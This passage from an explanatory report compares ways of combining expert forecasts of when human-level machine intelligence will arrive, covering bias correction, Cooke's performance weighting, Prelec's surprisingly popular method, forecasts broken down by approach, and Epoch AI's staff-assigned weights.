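| Share of the gap due to selection | The ten's corrected forecast | Combined, equal heads | Combined, equal groups |
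|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 15% | 35% |
| A quarter | 44% | 13% | 27% |
| Half | 29% | 12% | 20% |
| Three-quarters | 18% | 11% | 14% |
| All | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Giving the ten researchers more weight raises the forecast, and correcting for their optimism lowers it. If the correction removes half of the gap, they would need 26% of the weight, 2.6 times their share of the group, to return the forecast to 15%. An analyst who accepts both the dilution claim and the selection argument could therefore arrive at the same forecast as a simple average.

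If insiders are well informed but biased, an analyst can reasonably correct their forecasts for bias and also give them more weight. The correction comes first, because the corrected forecasts deserve more weight than the originals did.

The ninety's forecast also needs a small upward correction. If half of the gap comes from selection and the errors cancel across the panel, the ten's forecast falls to 32%, the ninety's rises to 11%, and the average with each person weighted equally is 13%.

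The method's weakness is that d is unknown. AI Impacts suggests that if the gap between AGI researchers and others is not due to bias, one group probably had extra information, and it would be worth finding out what that was. If insiders can share what they know, others can update their own forecasts, and the analyst doesn't have to choose d. Researchers at companies often can't share their evidence because it is confidential.

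### Weights from tested accuracy

Roger Cooke's classical model, which he developed in the late 1980s, replaces assumptions about who knows more with a test. It works as follows:

1. An analyst collects seed questions from the experts' own field. The analyst knows the answers or will soon learn them, but the experts don't.
2. For each question, an expert gives a low value, a middle value and a high value, with a 5%, 50% and 95% chance that the truth lies below them. These divide the possible answers into four ranges, with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.
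3. The analyst counts how often the truth fell in each range and calculates a score for accuracy, C.
4. A second score, I, rewards experts for giving narrow ranges.
5. Each expert's weight is proportional to C × I, or zero if C is below a cut-off. The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the best score on the seed questions.

With N questions, the accuracy score starts from

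T = 2N × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ)

where sₖ is the share of true answers that fell in range k and pₖ is the share that should have. C is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by bad luck, according to a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

Suppose two researchers forecast ten AI benchmarks. One result is above the first researcher's high value, five are between her middle and high values, and four are between her low and middle values. Her T is 1.5 and her C is 0.68. The second researcher expected slower progress. Four results are above his high value, five are between his middle and high values, and one is between his low and middle values. His T is 14.7 and his C is 0.002. If their ranges are equally narrow, she gets about 320 times his weight.

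The model therefore tends to put nearly all the weight on one or two people. The combined forecast could be close to 60% if the best scorer on the panel of 100 were one of the ten, or 10% if the best scorer were one of the ninety. The researchers' approach would affect the forecast only through their scores.

The method has done fairly well in other fields. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) analysed 49 studies with 530 experts, on subjects such as ice sheets and food-borne disease. The analysis repeatedly used 80% of the seed questions to set the weights and the rest to score the weighted forecasts. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. The performance-weighted forecasts were slightly less well calibrated but considerably more precise, and their advantage was largest where one expert got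 all the weight.

Cooke and colleagues also tested whether the differences between experts were due to luck. They shuffled the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times. If luck explained all the differences, the real panel's average accuracy would beat that of 95% of the shuffled panels in two or three studies, but it did so in 20. They estimate that luck alone may explain the differences in about a fifth of the studies. This is good evidence for the general idea behind the dilution claim, that counting every expert equally can waste real differences in skill.

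The gain in accuracy was smaller for single best estimates. Averaging the experts' middle values typically gave errors 1.65 times as large as performance weighting did. Averaging their whole probability curves with equal weights, as the ESPAI team does, removed most of that disadvantage, and performance weighting cut the remaining error by only about 12%.

Earlier comparisons made the method look better than this. Cooke's weights beat equal ones in 44 of 45 older studies, but *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that the comparison used Cooke's own scoring formula and the same questions that had determined the weights. Cooke and colleagues later tested the weights on questions that had not been used to set them, but still used Cooke's formula to score the results. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* acknowledges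 that a true test, on the questions an expert panel was convened to answer, is rarely possible. Forecasts of when HLMI will arrive can't be tested this way until it does.

AI would be a difficult field for the method because the answers to its seed questions tend to share a common cause. The preprint *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) shows that one shared surprise can make well-calibrated experts score badly. In simulations with strongly related questions, the standard score rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts, instead of the intended 5%. In three real studies, 18 to 21 questions carried about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. Ten AI benchmarks that all depend on better language models might carry only as much information as a few independent ones.

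Calleo also simulated forecasts on new questions and scored them with a different formula from Cooke's. Performance weights without a cut-off did 13–19% better than equal weights, but the usual version with an optimised cut-off did little or no better. So it may be better to give more weight to accurate experts than to rely on only one or two of them. Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020), in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, cite a related argument for equal weights, that they avoid the uncertainty of estimating each expert's weight.

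Simply adding seed questions to the ESPAI can't be expected to give the same results. Cooke and colleagues advise against mailing questionnaires to a large group of experts for this purpose, and prefer interviews or supervised sessions. Prestige is not a substitute for the test either. Cooke writes in *Resources* that good forecasting does not correlate with citations or status.

### Answers that are more popular than expected

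Drazen Prelec's "surprisingly popular" method doesn't need people's results on past questions. Each person answers a question and predicts how others will answer it. The analyst picks the answer that was more popular than the group predicted. For example, many people think that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Those who know that it is Harrisburg also tend to know that others get it wrong, so they predict many votes for Philadelphia. Harrisburg gets more votes than the group predicted, so the analyst picks it.

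*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) tested the method on state capitals, general knowledge, dermatologists' judgements of skin lesions and the prices of artworks. The method made fewer errors than a majority vote.

An analyst could apply it by asking the panel whether HLMI is more likely than not by the date. Ten people say yes. If the ten expect 15% of the panel to say yes and the ninety expect 5%, the average prediction is 6%. The actual share is 10%, which is higher, so the method's answer is "yes". If the ninety had expected 20%, the average prediction would be above 10% and the answer would be "no".

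The ninety might well expect too many yes votes, because the heads of AI companies get so much publicity for their early dates. The result would then depend on how visible the ten's opinion is as well as on what they know. The method also produces an answer rather than a probability, though researchers could adapt it. Its successes so far are on questions that somebody could already answer, whereas even the best-informed person is guessing about HLMI.

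The existing surveys don't have the data for this method. The ESPAI asked respondents how much they disagreed with the typical researcher, but not what share of researchers would give each answer. LEAP asked its members to predict the panel's votes, but those votes would be cast at the end of 2030.

### Asking about each approach separately

A survey could also split the HLMI question into parts and give different people the most influence over different parts. If Aₖ means that approach k is the first to reach HLMI, then

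P(HLMI by t) = Σ P(Aₖ) × P(HLMI by t, if Aₖ)

The cases must not overlap, and they must include approaches that nobody has thought of yet.

The panel's answers might break down like this, with invented figures that reproduce the original 60% and 10%:

| | General approach gets there first | HLMI by the date if it does | HLMI by the date if it doesn't | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ten | 80% | 70% | 20% | 60% |
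| The ninety | 20% | 30% | 5% | 10% |

An analyst might trust the ten on how soon their own approach would succeed, and the ninety on how soon the others would. Everyone could have an equal say on which will get there first, which gives the general approach 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 20 = 26%. The combined forecast is

0.26 × 70 + 0.74 × 5 ≈ 22%

This gives the ten more influence where they have direct experience, without letting them decide whether their approach is the right one. Selection is most likely to have biased them on that question, since they chose the approach. The forecast would be 57% if the analyst let the ten decide it and 18% if the ninety decided.

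Most of the disagreement is now about which approach will succeed, so the method locates the problem but doesn't solve it. Sarma and colleagues describe a similar question as arguably the central disagreement in the field: whether scaling existing methods will be enough for AGI. They divide it into whether scaling will keep improving the models and whether the improvements will add up to general intelligence.

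The analyst can also introduce an error by averaging each column over all 100 people and then combining the averages. This gives about 14%, while weighting the overall forecasts equally gives 15%. The results differ because the people who think the general approach will win are also the ones who expect it to be quick.

People may also find the questions hard to answer. A roboticist who gives language models a 2% chance of getting there first has probably not thought much about when they would get there. Systems that combine two approaches would not fit neatly under either. If an approach fails, nobody can score the forecasts of when it would have succeeded. No large timeline survey seems to have asked for both parts.

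### How Epoch AI weighted timeline forecasts

Epoch AI has weighted timeline forecasts by how much its staff trusted them. Eight staff members considered five models and five judgement-based forecasts, mostly from around 2022. They estimated how likely each model's assumptions were to be essentially right, and how likely each forecaster or group was to be well calibrated on this question. Epoch AI scaled each person's answers to add up to one, then averaged them across the staff members.

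| Forecast | Weight | 50% date | Chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety, eight forecasters with strong records | 0.40 | 2043 | 60% |
| Metaculus, 314 forecasters | 0.23 | 2039 | 63% |
| Ajeya Cotra, a timelines researcher | 0.17 | 2040 | 60% |
| Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI timelines | 0.12 | 2060 | 44% |
| ESPAI 2022, 738 researchers | 0.08 | 2059 | 40% |
| Combined | 1.00 | 2045 | 57% |

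Per person, each Samotsvety forecaster had about 460 times the weight of an ESPAI respondent. This weighting is far more unequal than any version of the dilution claim requires, but it favours people with good forecasting records, not researchers working on a general approach.

Epoch AI combined these five forecasts using a geometric mean of odds with unequal weights. Equal weights would have given about 53% by 2050 instead of 57%, a small difference because the forecasts were fairly close together.

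The weights mattered more for the models, which disagreed more. Cotra's "biological anchors" model, which compares the computing power available for AI with estimates of what brains and evolution used, gave a 47% chance by 2050 and got half the weight. Three of the other four gave 11% or less. Epoch AI's weighted average was 27%, while a simple average would have been about 20%. Epoch AI used the arithmetic mean for the models because each starts from different assumptions. Each weight represents the probability that a model's assumptions are right, as in the formula for separate approaches. But the weights add up to one, so they don't allow for the possibility that all five models are wrong.

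The staff's weights were personal judgements, and ranged from 0.14 to 0.83 for the biological anchors model and from 0.01 to 0.18 for the ESPAI. Epoch AI suggests that Samotsvety and Metaculus did well partly because most of the staff already knew and trusted them. The two also overlap, since Samotsvety chose its members partly for their results on Metaculus, and Epoch AI did not adjust for shared evidence. It warns readers not to take the numbers too literally, and notes that the sources don't all forecast the same event.

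### The remedies compared

The effects in this table are for the hypothetical panel, starting from 15%.

| Remedy | Data needed | Effect on the forecast | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match population shares | Size of each group in the population | Up if the ten are under-represented, down if over-represented | Ignores unequal knowledge |
| Equal weight for each approach | Who works on which approach | Usually up, to 35% with two groups | Depends on how the analyst divides the field |
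| Allow for shared evidence | Correlations between past errors | Usually up, to 34% at r = 0.5 | Assumes independent, equally reliable groups |
| Discount for optimism | Share of the gap due to selection | Down, to 12% if the share is half | May remove real knowledge |
| Weight by tested accuracy | Scores on many related questions | Up or down, between 10% and 60% | Skill may not carry over to HLMI |
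| Surprisingly popular answer | Predictions of others' answers | Favours "yes" or "no" | Publicity can distort the predictions |
| Ask about each approach | Each approach's chance of success, and its date | Up to 22% with the invented answers | People still disagree about which approach will win |
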